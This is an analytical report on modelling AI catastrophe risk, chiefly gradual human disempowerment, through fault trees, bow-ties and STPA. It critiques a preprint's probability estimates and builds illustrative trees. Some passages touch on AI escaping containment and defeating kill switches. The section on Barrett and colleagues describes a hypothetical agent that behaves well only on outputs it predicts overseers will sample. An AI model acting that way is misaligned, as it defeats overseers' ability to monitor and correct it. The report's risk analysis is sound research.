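| People use AI as a weapon | 0.10 | Access control and licensing (0.45); international governance (0.55) | 0.025 |

The results add up to about 12.4 per cent. The preprint also gives each input a range. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total is slightly higher than 12.4 per cent because some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The middle 90 per cent of the totals lie between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

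That interval is very narrow for a forecast of an unprecedented event over more than forty years. The inputs are much less certain. The failure probability of scalable alignment techniques, methods meant to keep AI systems on task as they become more capable, ranges from 0.35 to 0.55. By the preprint's own account, several ranges have no direct quotation in the literature to support them. The 60 per cent chance that containment fails rests partly on a role-playing game in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to persuade another, playing a guard, to let it out.

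The interval is narrow because the computer draws each of the 23 inputs independently, so high and low values partly cancel in most runs. The total would be 4.3 per cent with every input at the bottom of its range and 30.1 per cent with every input at the top, but independent draws almost never produce a total close to either. If the inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90 per cent interval of about 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, more than five times as wide.

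The inputs probably do move together to some extent. They come from a small, overlapping literature, and anyone who is too optimistic about one way of controlling AI may well be too optimistic about the rest. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving only the six starting probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raises the estimate from about 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, a range that extends well beyond the published interval. The preprint nevertheless treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under its assumptions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current models assume independent parameters, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". They explain that modellers make it anyway because they would otherwise have to estimate the relationship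 between every pair of parameters. Five parameters have ten pairs, ten have 45, and the preprint's 23 inputs have 253.

The table also lists some barriers more than once. Scalable alignment techniques guard against three of the six threats, yet the preprint treats them as separate barriers that fail independently. If those techniques did not work at all, all three threats would lose a barrier at once, and the total would rise from 12.4 to about 19.5 per cent. If they worked perfectly, it would fall to about 6.6 per cent. Weighted by the 0.45 chance of failure, the two cases still average 12.4 per cent, so sharing a barrier across threats does not bias the headline figure, although that figure matches neither case.

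Dependence between barriers against the same threat is worse, because it makes the estimate too low. The probability that the hardware failsafe and the kill switches both fail is 0.39 if they are independent, but up to 0.60 if whatever defeats one tends to defeat the other. An AI that can disable one off-switch can probably disable another. The preprint acknowledges that assuming independence may underestimate correlated failures.

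### Disempowerment on the wrong side of the diagram

The preprint's bow-tie diagram shows six consequences that follow after people lose control of an AI with "autonomous strategic agency". One of the six groups human marginalisation with disempowerment and extinction. The other five are infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, the permanent lock-in of non-human values, and cascading failures across the world.

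Gradual disempowerment doesn't require such a loss of control, since companies and governments could replace people with obedient AI systems. None of the six threats describes that, and the barriers on the right of the diagram don't suit it either. The preprint relies on emergency shutdown, emergency isolation and international enforcement to prevent marginalisation. A shutdown might stop a rogue system, but people whose food supply and public services depended on AI would have strong reasons not to shut it down.

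The preprint estimates a combined probability of about 23 per cent that all three barriers fail. Multiplying this by the chance of losing control gives a probability of roughly 3 per cent for marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction by 2070. That figure covers only routes that begin with an AI escaping control, so it is not an estimate of gradual disempowerment.

The preprint also measures severity incorrectly. It gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, describes this as the severity to expect once people have lost control, and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. But its formula already multiplies each consequence's score by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives a severity of more than 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the scores of consequences that can occur together. The low score is therefore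 no evidence that people could limit the damage after losing control.

### A diagram of gradual loss of control

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a flowchart rather than a fault tree for gradual loss of control. It is one of six flowcharts, and the others cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, a sudden AI takeover, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each risk has a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the gradual case, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. The flowchart follows one scenario, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose economically viable jobs, and they eventually cannot afford what they need to survive.

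This has the right subject, and it leads Chin to a sensible conclusion about where to intervene. For biological weapons, developers could limit what a model can do. That is much harder for gradual loss of control, because people want AI systems to be generally capable. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's social and economic needs are met.

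Those two measures protect against different outcomes, though, which a single chain doesn't show. If a government paid everyone a generous basic income, people could afford food without jobs, and the last step of the scenario would not happen. They might still lose their autonomy, which is the consequence Chin wants to prevent. To draw a fault tree, the analyst would have to say whether people lose autonomy because they are poor, because nobody needs their work, or only when both are true. A basic income would be enough to prevent the loss if both causes are required (an AND gate), but not if either is sufficient (an OR gate).

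Chin's "event" is also more gradual than the word suggests. Chin remarks that no single event triggers environmental damage, because the harm builds up continuously, and the displacement of labour builds up continuously too. Chin's historical analogy, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, fits no better. American share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost 1 trillion dollars in market value. The crash was sudden and soon reversed, unlike gradual disempowerment, though the years in which algorithms gradually took over trading do resemble a slow loss of control.

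Fault trees may not be the right tool for gradual loss of control, by Chin's own classification. Chin describes it as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many agents, and recommends traditional risk management techniques only for linear risks. For non-linear ones, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how interactions within a system lead to accidents. Chin nonetheless draws the flowchart as a straight line from capability to harm, but acknowledges that each diagram shows only one scenario, without probabilities, and that others are plausible.

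### Failure modes that nobody can list

A fault tree with a probability at the top is supposed to cover all the ways the top event could happen, whereas a flowchart can leave out scenarios without claiming anything about them. Jackson and colleagues consider this requirement one of the main obstacles to using classical methods for advanced AI. In nuclear power and aerospace, analysts can usually specify and bound the ways a system might fail. AI systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings, so they can fail in ways that are hard to list beforehand. Even in cybersecurity, the well-established lists of attack methods are only partial, and for loss of control there are no past cases to build a list from.

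Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they count only the scenarios that somebody thought of. The preprint's 12.8 per cent could still be too high, because a partial list gives a lower bound only if its entries are accurate, and these may be too high as well as too low. The preprint adds its six threats together as though no two could occur at once, but an AI that seeks power might well hide its aims and defeat its off-switches too, so the total counts some futures more than once.

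For gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on AI systems malfunctioning, people's responses may be harder to list than the causes. Societies could invent new taxes, forms of ownership or political rights that no analyst has included as a safeguard. An incomplete tree would not give even a reliable lower bound on the risk, because omitting safeguards makes the estimate too high, while omitting causes makes it too low.

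The workshop covered catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control but excluded labour displacement, though Jackson and colleagues think some of the methodological questions may carry over. Two other problems clearly carry over. Most risk models describe a single point in time, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and the field has not agreed on whether fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks best suit a given AI risk. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, handle dependence better than simple fault trees, but standard ones cannot represent feedback loops either.

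No one can check these models of AI catastrophe against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. The catastrophes have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models on different assumptions and seeing where they agree. Two models might give very different probabilities but still rank the same interventions in the same order, which would help someone decide what to do first.

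ASI-PATH, the bow-tie and Chin's flowchart all fail that test for gradual disempowerment. The first two mostly recommend making AI systems safer and restricting who can build or use them. Chin focuses mostly on how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs. The recommendations differ more because the models are meant to prevent different outcomes than because of a disagreement about what works.

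## What does a fault tree of human disempowerment look like?

Kulveit and colleagues make their case in prose, without a fault tree. The illustrative tree below, made for this reference, uses the construction rules to translate their argument into gates. They might well object to parts of it. It is more useful for finding where their argument doesn't specify which gate to use than for forecasting.

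In the conditional wording, the top event is a failure on demand, meaning that if people tried to redirect their society through the economy, the state and culture, they would fail. Chin and colleagues give a reason to make redirection the test. Because humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, they understand control at that scale as a collective capacity to "set and reset goals". A society that kept delivering whatever people had wanted in 2030 but ignored everything they wanted afterwards would fail this test because people could not reset its goals.

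### Six basic events

Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on the economy, culture and states, which they think "collectively represent the foundations of our society". They mention that similar arguments might apply to research and law. Leaving these out keeps the tree small, but Vesely and colleagues warn that where an analyst draws a system's boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis can be.

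The second of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims suggests how one of these three channels fails: "There are effectively two ways these systems maintain their alignment". The two ways are explicit and implicit influence. If either is enough to keep a channel open, the channel fails only when both are lost, so the tree needs an AND gate there.

People explicitly influence the economy through actions such as strikes, boycotts, donations and buying products that match their values. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, because "most of what drives the economy is implicit human preferences", which show in what people buy and the work they do.

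Citizens influence states explicitly through elections and public consultations, and implicitly because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues write that "the implicit pressures from state dependence on citizens may be even more significant" than the explicit democratic ones. Even to collect taxes and keep order, states rely on most people complying without constant coercion.

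The implicit influence over culture is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread and have always "depended on their human hosts". A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human believers to survive. People also steer culture deliberately, through education, criticism, content moderation and the promotion of particular values, which Kulveit and colleagues call "another source of alignment between culture and humanity".

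That gives two basic events for each channel, or six in all:

```
People could not redirect their society if they tried
└─ AND or OR?
   ├─ The economy fails as a channel
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Ei: the economy no longer needs people's work and spending
   │     └─ Ex: strikes, boycotts and donations would have no effect
   ├─ The state fails as a channel
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Si: the state no longer needs its citizens' labour
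   │     └─ Sx: votes, lawsuits and protests would have no effect
   └─ Culture fails as a channel
      └─ AND
         ├─ Ci: culture no longer needs people in order to spread
         └─ Cx: teaching, criticism and moderation would have no effect
```

The labels are shorter than Vesely and colleagues recommend. When one failure changes the conditions for another, they ask analysts to write the second as "input B given the occurrence of A". A strike in an economy that doesn't need workers is very different from a strike today, so the full label for $E_x$ would be "strikes, boycotts and donations would have no effect, given that the economy no longer needs people's work and spending".

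### Does a working state rescue the economy?

The top event requires all three channels to fail, which suggests an AND gate. But if the failure of one channel always caused the other two to fail, one failure would be enough to cause the top event.

Under the second half of the "No Miracles" rule, if a part would block a fault by working normally, the fault can pass only if something defeats that part, and the tree must show this with an AND gate. Whether the state needs such a gate depends on what it normally does when the economy stops needing people. It might redistribute income or limit automation, in which case the state also has to fail before people lose their influence. Or it might do what the richest companies want, as states often do already, and people could then lose their influence without the state failing.

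An OR gate here seems to break the rule that causality never passes through an OR gate, because the loss of the economy would be causing the loss of the state. In fact the OR gate is an abbreviation. Write $E$, $S$ and $C$ for the economy, the state and culture each failing by itself. If any such failure spreads to all three channels, then each channel fails whenever $E$, $S$ or $C$ occurs, and the top event is

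$$T = (E + S + C)(E + S + C)(E + S + C) = E + S + C$$

The AND gate still requires every channel to fail, but that no longer provides any protection, because the others fail once the economy does. The full label for the first input to the OR gate would be "people could not redirect their society, because the economy failed as a channel and the others followed".

Kulveit and colleagues present the AND reading as a natural objection to their argument, namely that the three systems might "keep each other aligned through checks and balances". Chin and colleagues write more generally that humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many parts with "uncorrelated failure modes".

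Even a state that served only the rich might limit automation. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models an economy in which workers are more likely to revolt as inequality between capital and labour grows. When firms decide separately how much to automate, they raise capital's share of income and make a successful revolt more likely. The state represents the owners of capital, so it prefers to regulate automation to reduce that threat. However, it can also redistribute income or repress political action, and both allow more automation. Workers are protected in this model by their ability to threaten the owners, which an army of machines would largely remove.

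Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, and so describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to mobilise against AI, perhaps well before it has the effects they fear, because people act on how they interpret a situation and not only on the facts. The objection is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider states and culture as restraints on the economy and argue that these restraints may backfire. But they don't show that resistance would always fail, which an OR gate requires. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and the paper describes its own historical analogies as mainly heuristic.

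The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks more simply whether people could respond to the problems as they emerge. Its author guesses that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues give three arguments against relying on checks and balances, but only two bear on the gate. One is that influence between systems can do harm as easily as good, so "we should not expect misalignment to remain confined to any specific societal system". Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence state policy and public attitudes. The example supports both readings, since many states later restricted smoking and tobacco advertising anyway. But those states still depended on their citizens, and AI might remove that dependence.

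Another argument is that supporting people who no longer have jobs can make the state a weaker safeguard, because they come to depend on its payments when it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write, "The burden of aligning the economy is simply shifted onto the state." This is a good reason to doubt that the state would remain a separate safeguard, but it doesn't justify an OR gate, because a state under strain has not necessarily failed.

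The remaining argument is that companies, governments and individuals have the same incentives to adopt AI. That makes all six basic events more likely, but it doesn't establish how they combine. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it describes a future around 2049 in which the economy, politics and culture are so closely coupled that people lose their agency in all three at once. The top event would then occur under either gate.

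### Working out both versions

With an AND gate at the top, the expression for the top event has a single term:

$$T = E_i E_x S_i S_x C_i C_x$$

There is one minimal cut set, and it contains all six events. Negating the expression gives six minimal path sets of one event each:

$$T' = E_i' + E_x' + S_i' + S_x' + C_i' + C_x'$$

Disempowerment requires all six events, so preventing any one of them is enough. For instance, if votes still change what the state does, people can redirect their society whatever has happened to the economy and culture.

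With an OR gate, the expression is

$$T = E_i E_x + S_i S_x + C_i C_x$$

Now there are three minimal cut sets of two events each. To prevent the top event, people have to keep all three channels open:

$$T' = (E_i' + E_x')(S_i' + S_x')(C_i' + C_x')$$

Each bracket has two options, so multiplying out gives eight (2 × 2 × 2) minimal path sets of three events each. In one set, strikes still work, votes still work and culture still depends on people.

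Suppose the six basic events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. No evidence supports either assumption, and the events probably aren't independent, but these assumptions make the two versions easy to compare. Under the AND gate, the probability of the top event is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent. Under the OR gate, each channel fails with a probability of 0.25, so all three survive with a probability of $0.75^3$, or about 42.2 per cent, which leaves 57.8 per cent for the top event. Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets, the shortcut that worked for the chain of command, would give 75 per cent, which is too high because the shortcut is accurate only when the probabilities are small.

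There are also versions in between. Perhaps any two working channels can rescue the third, but one cannot rescue two. The top event then occurs when at least two channels fail:

| Upper gate | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets | Top event if each basic event has probability 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: all three channels must fail | 1 set of 6 events | 6 sets of 1 event | 0.0001% | 1.6% | 53.1% |
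| Any two must fail | 3 sets of 4 events | 12 sets of 2 events | 0.03% | 15.6% | 90.5% |
| OR: one failure is enough | 3 sets of 2 events | 8 sets of 3 events | 3.0% | 57.8% | 99.3% |

The choice of gate matters most to someone who thinks the basic events are unlikely. If each has a probability of 0.1, the top event is almost 30,000 times as likely with the OR gate as with the AND gate. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is less than twice as likely. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every basic event and still disagree, because they chose different gates, about whether gradual disempowerment is a remote possibility or a serious risk.

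Neither extreme is very convincing. The OR gate implies that people would lose control of their governments whenever they lost control of their culture, and the AND gate implies that one surviving form of influence is enough to redirect a whole society. People who could still teach and criticise might keep a lively culture, but they would have very little power if nothing they said affected any company or government. Requiring two channels to fail avoids both problems, but it treats the three channels as interchangeable, and a state can probably do more for a failing economy than a culture can.

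### What the prose left undecided

The upper gate is at least a dispute that Kulveit and colleagues recognise. Drawing the tree also raises questions that they don't discuss.

One concerns the lower gates. Having "two ways" of keeping a system aligned does not mean that either is enough alone. If a state serves its citizens only when it both needs them and has to face them in elections, then losing either condition is enough to close the channel, and the lower gates should be OR gates. With every basic event still at 0.5, this change would raise the probability of the top event from 1.6 to 42.2 per cent under the upper AND gate, and from 57.8 to 98.4 per cent under the upper OR gate. The choice of gates alone can therefore move the result from 1.6 to 98.4 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues' own third claim, that relying less on people weakens both kinds of influence, makes the lower AND gates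 look doubtful.

A basic income is as hard to place here as it was in Chin's flowchart, because $E_i$ combines people's work and spending. If AI systems did all the work and the state gave everyone money, companies would still compete for customers, who could still boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues count both work and spending as sources of influence but don't explain whether one could make up for the loss of the other.

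The tree also has no event for people becoming unable to regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki draw gradual disempowerment as a chain: people transfer important decisions to AI, their agency erodes, and finally they lose the means of restoring it. In a fault tree, this chain would be a PRIORITY AND gate, the symbol Vesely and colleagues use for an AND gate whose inputs must occur in order. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence that people delegate many decisions to AI doesn't show that they couldn't take those decisions back.

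A fault tree tends to hide the distinction between temporary and permanent loss. Vesely and colleagues explain that analysts who draw a tree in effect treat every system as unrepairable. That is reasonable for a missile in flight, but societies have often restored rights they had lost. Any tree whose top event is meant to be permanent should therefore have a separate box for losing the ability to restore them. This tree leaves permanence as a separate question.

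### One event, one level further down

Any of the six basic events could become the top of a smaller tree. The best candidate is $S_i$, "the state no longer needs its citizens' labour", because scholars have long written about how states depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence drove states to become more inclusive. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

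They then examine three things that citizens provide, namely tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. If a state that still needed its citizens for one of these would still have to take account of them, an AND gate joins the three:

```
The state no longer needs its citizens' labour
└─ AND?
   ├─ It no longer needs taxes on their work
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Taxes on people's work bring in little
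   │     └─ Another source of revenue replaces them
   ├─ It no longer needs them as soldiers and police
   └─ It no longer needs them to make and apply the law
```

The construction rules add a second condition to the tax branch. Taxes on people's work must bring in little, and the state must also have another source of revenue, because otherwise it is short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation could affect budgets in the 27 countries of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises value added by 12 per cent but moves income towards capital, which governments tax more lightly. If public services grow with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percentage point of value added. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, it falls by 1.5 points. The model leaves out any loss of jobs, so it probably understates the pressure on budgets.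 Under existing tax systems, automation might therefore shrink the revenue from work without replacing it, and a government that needs money has good reason to care about the people who still earn wages.

The second condition might come from a policy meant to help. A 2026 position paper proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It warns that states living on revenue from AI would neglect their citizens, as states living on oil do, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But a token tax would also free the state from needing taxes on wages, so it would protect people only if they kept some control over how the government spent the money. In its comparison with oil states, the paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudis or Omanis,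 whose position is closer to relative disempowerment.

The AND gate in this smaller tree is hard to defend. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, still need soldiers, police and officials. If the gate were right, their citizens would have kept all their implicit influence. But Kulveit and colleagues report that such states become more autonomous from their citizens and can use their wealth to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. An OR gate is no better, because it would mean these citizens had lost all their implicit influence.

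Taxes may also be in the wrong place in the tree. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) points out that citizens who have to pay taxes are more likely to feel they own what the government does and to demand representation. This effect concerns citizens' willingness to speak, while Kulveit and colleagues mostly stress the state's incentive to listen. If the effect on citizens is stronger, the end of income tax belongs at least partly under $S_x$, with votes and protests.

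Writers disagree about the inputs too. A forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, also lists three ways AI could free governments from their people: cheaper surveillance, production without human labour, and a military of autonomous weapons. Surveillance isn't something citizens provide, and the list omits the law. Under an AND gate, each extra input makes the event look less likely. Adding a level with three independent inputs at 0.5 lowers the probability of $S_i$ from 0.5 to 0.125, and that of the top event from 57.8 to 47.3 per cent under the upper OR gate, although nothing in the world has changed.

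$S_i$ may be the wrong event. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a personal essay, gives the example of serfs in the Russian Empire, who had no say in how the empire was run even though it needed their labour. The essay attributes power to weapons, solidarity and the ability to coordinate. On that view, a state's need for labour gives people influence only if they can refuse together to supply it, and $S_i$ should read "citizens can no longer withhold anything the state needs". Conversely, pensioners are a powerful group of voters in many democracies, although no state depends on their labour. But they live among workers whom the state needs, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

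So the state's need for labour is not sufficient to give people influence, and it may not be necessary either. Vesely and colleagues mark this situation with a diamond instead of the circle they use for an ordinary basic event. The diamond means that the analyst has left the event undeveloped, either because it matters too little or because the information isn't available. All six events at the bottom of the larger tree should probably be diamonds.

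Vesely and colleagues also describe a type of INHIBIT gate for a cause that is necessary but only sometimes sufficient. The analyst writes beside the gate how often the cause produces the effect. For the tax branch, that figure would be how often states stopped listening to their citizens after they stopped needing their taxes. Rentier states are the obvious source for this figure, but all of them have still needed people to serve in their armed forces.

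## Can a society fail when none of its parts fails?

In most engineering fault trees, a branch ends with something that broke or someone who slipped, such as a corroded contact or a valve left shut. "The state no longer needs its citizens' labour" is neither. A country could reach that point while its firms made honest profits, its voters chose the better candidates and its ministries kept to their budgets. This leads to an objection to using fault trees for gradual disempowerment at all:

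1. A fault tree explains its top event by faults, and every branch ends in one.
2. A fault is a part of the system not doing what it is meant to do.
3. In gradual disempowerment, every part might do what it is meant to do. A firm that replaces its accountants with cheaper software is doing its job, and so is a ministry that answers letters faster with AI.
4. People could therefore lose their influence without a single fault, and the analyst would have nothing to put at the foot of the tree.

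The second premise misdescribes the method. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure, in which a part doesn't work, from a fault, which also covers a part that works at the wrong moment. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is a fault. In an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an order and then two amended versions, each by a different messenger. All three messengers arrived, but out of sequence, and the battle went worse as a result. Since a fault can occur when nothing has failed, anyone making the objection has to show that the firms, voters and ministries are free of faults in this wider sense too.

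### Primary, secondary and command faults

Vesely and colleagues sort component faults into three kinds. A primary fault happens under conditions the part was built for, as when a tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. A secondary fault happens when conditions exceed what the part was built for, as when the tank bursts above its rated pressure. In a command fault, the part works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because of a signal from elsewhere. Their example is an arming device in a warhead that closes too soon because a device upstream sent a false signal.

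Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on primary faults in a society, such as an official taking bribes or an election office losing ballots.

Secondary faults are more promising. Legislators designed income taxes for economies in which most people earn wages, and the right to strike for economies in which employers need workers. If these institutions fail under other conditions, an analyst could call the failures secondary faults. But engineers rate a tank for a certain pressure, and nobody has rated a parliament for the share of work that AI does. Without a rating, the analyst can say that conditions exceeded the limit only after the institution has failed.

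The command fault fits the third premise best. A firm that automates because customers reward low prices is working properly, though perhaps at a time when society would be better off if it didn't automate. To explain a command fault, the analyst has to trace the signal back to its source. In the drawbridge example the search ends with the attendant, but for the firm it leads to customers and competitors, who are also behaving normally. Some of them are reacting to the firm itself, so the search can go in a circle without reaching a basic event.

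It is also hard to say which firm acted at the wrong time. Suppose a country has 20 large employers, and workers lose their influence over the economy once any 14 of them have automated. An analyst can model this with a gate that outputs a fault when at least 14 of its 20 inputs occur. The tree then has 38,760 minimal cut sets, each a list of 14 employers that did nothing unusual. The tree is logically correct, but the harm comes from the total, so a list of employers is a poor guide to what anyone should do about it.

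Under the "No Miracles" rule, analysts assume that components work normally. They could therefore treat ordinary automation as background and build a tree that shows mainly the safeguards that failed to stop it. That tree would make sense if the safeguards existed, but often they don't, and a law that was never passed can't be listed as a safeguard that failed.

### Perrow, Rasmussen and Leveson

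Several theories of safety start from the idea that looking for the broken part is a mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents because of two properties. Interactive complexity means the parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's theory gives less support than its reputation suggests to the objection that a system can fail when none of its parts fails, because the accidents it describes usually begin with several small failures that combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, one of those failures was a relief valve that stuck open. Gradual disempowerment also takes years, which should leave people time to step in, unless they have become too dependent on AI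 to use that time.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave an account in 1997 that fits the case better. He pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort, so both drift away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, which nobody can see clearly. Rasmussen applied this to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who designed the ship, managed the harbour and set the timetable had each made decisions that were reasonable locally but together left little margin for error.

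A firm that automates to stay solvent and an official who uses AI to clear a backlog are drifting in this way. The ferry case differs in two ways. Its drift ended in an ordinary failure, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep and the ship sailed with them open. The capsizing also showed everyone where the boundary had been, whereas people who gradually lost their influence might never get such a signal.

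In remarks reported by the trade magazine Control, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson attributes the growing number of accidents in which "nothing failed" to interactive complexity and tighter coupling. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of failures. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a "process model" of its current state. Control can be inadequate even if every component works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, its leg sensors gave false signals, as could be expected. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

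*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a more everyday example from the ferries of Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

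An analyst could draw this accident as a fault tree, with an AND gate joining the device to the movement of the ferry. It would count as a command fault. The example therefore shows only that someone looking for broken parts is unlikely to think of such accidents, not that gates can't represent them. Leveson and Thomas go much further, claiming that in every comparison their method found all the scenarios that fault trees and other traditional methods found, plus many others, at a lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they cite workshop presentations instead of giving figures.

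### STPA applied to citizens and the state

The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Leveson and Thomas use it mostly on aircraft, but they also apply it to organisations and count law, culture and regulation as means of control. The analysis below, made for this report, applies STPA to one relation, citizens' control over the state.

The loss to prevent is that people can no longer redirect what the state does. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that would lead to that loss in the worst circumstances. One example is "the state runs a major public function in a way that its citizens could not make it change". Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that citizens must be able to make the state change how it runs any major public function. "The state uses AI in policing" is not a hazard, because a hazard must be a condition that the system should never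 be in. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" for the same reason. "Voters are apathetic" is not a hazard either, because it names a cause in one component.

In the control structure, citizens are the controller and the state is what they control. Their control actions are votes, lawsuits, protests and refusals to cooperate, and their feedback comes from the press, published records and their own dealings with officials. The state also has authority over citizens, so a full diagram would need a loop in the other direction. Treating citizens as one controller is also a large simplification. Leveson and Thomas group two or three pilots together as a flight crew, but citizens are less likely than pilots to share a goal.

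This step leaves no arrow for implicit influence, such as the influence people have when they keep a state running by going to work and paying taxes. Leveson and Thomas separate control from influence because control involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and these people are not trying to steer the state. The analysis can include implicit influence only as a condition on whether other control actions, such as a refusal to work, have any effect.

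**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the action "citizens demand that people take back a function from AI systems", with policing as the function, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Citizens make no demand while the state is replacing the last human officers |
| Provided, and leads to the hazard | Citizens win their demand by giving emergency powers to a government that they cannot then remove |
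| Too early, too late or out of order | Citizens make the demand after everyone who knew how to do the work has retired |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Citizens end a strike when ministers promise a review, before anything has changed |

In the third row, the voters voted, the ministry saved money and the AI systems followed their instructions. An analyst using STPA can record this case without classifying any of them as faulty.

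**Loss scenarios.** The analyst then looks for reasons the controller would act unsafely. For example, citizens might believe that officers still decide whom to stop and search, because the police publish the number of searches but not who or what ordered them. The analyst also looks for reasons a good control action would have no effect. Citizens might elect a government that orders the AI systems out of policing, but the order can't be carried out because there is nobody to replace them. The first scenario suggests that the police should publish which decisions AI systems make, and the second that they should keep enough trained officers to take over.

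These are more specific than anything in the tree of disempowerment. But STPA is a worst-case method that doesn't discount an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, so it can produce a long list of requirements without showing which matter most. It has no cut sets or path sets, and it doesn't show that a given set of requirements would be enough. It also assumes that someone can redesign the system, a role that in a society belongs partly to the state.

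### STPA applied to loss of control of AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI itself. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) They take the simplest kind of control loop, in which people oversee a working system that contains an AI, and ask how the AI could make control inadequate at each component. In a table, they trace unsafe control actions back to traits of the AI, such as deception, or to people's dependence on it. They intend the table as prompts for whoever has to keep a particular system safe.

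Barrett and colleagues try the table on an invented case, an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. In one scenario, the agent can predict which of its outputs the overseers will sample, and behaves well only on those. In another, the agent has found better signs of a plot than the terms its overseers chose, so their correction makes it worse at its job. They report that the table was straightforward to use and that many of its rows applied. This is modest evidence, since they wrote the table, invented the case and did not compare the results with those of another method. They do not claim that their framework is the best or that it finds every route to loss of control.

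Barrett and colleagues mention gradual disempowerment but don't analyse it. They leave out regulators and other higher layers of control, interactions between separate systems, and systems with no single controller, which together make up most of a society. A short section on gradual change describes how control decays as organisations grow complacent and their understanding of the process goes out of date, until a triggering event exposes the weaknesses. They recommend regular audits and checks whenever a system changes. Like Kasirzadeh's account, the section covers only a slow decline that ends suddenly.

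One of the scenarios carries over to a whole society. The overseers know they should take an AI system offline but won't, because revenue, essential services or powerful investors depend on it. Nobody in this scenario is deceived and nothing has malfunctioned. In another, regulators relax a rule because no accident has happened, though that may have been luck.

### Can fault trees include causes that are not faults?

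People who use fault trees can fairly reply that the trees have long included human and organisational causes. Vesely and colleagues split "valve is closed due to human error" into a valve left closed after a test and a valve closed by mistake during maintenance. They treat the bridge attendant as part of the system, and Stephens's trees for schools consisted largely of organisational causes. Vesely and colleagues also use a house-shaped symbol for an event that is expected to happen and is not a fault. ASI-PATH includes the condition that people build a seed AI, which its builders would call a success. The algebra works for any statement that is either true or false, so "most large employers have automated" can be a basic event.

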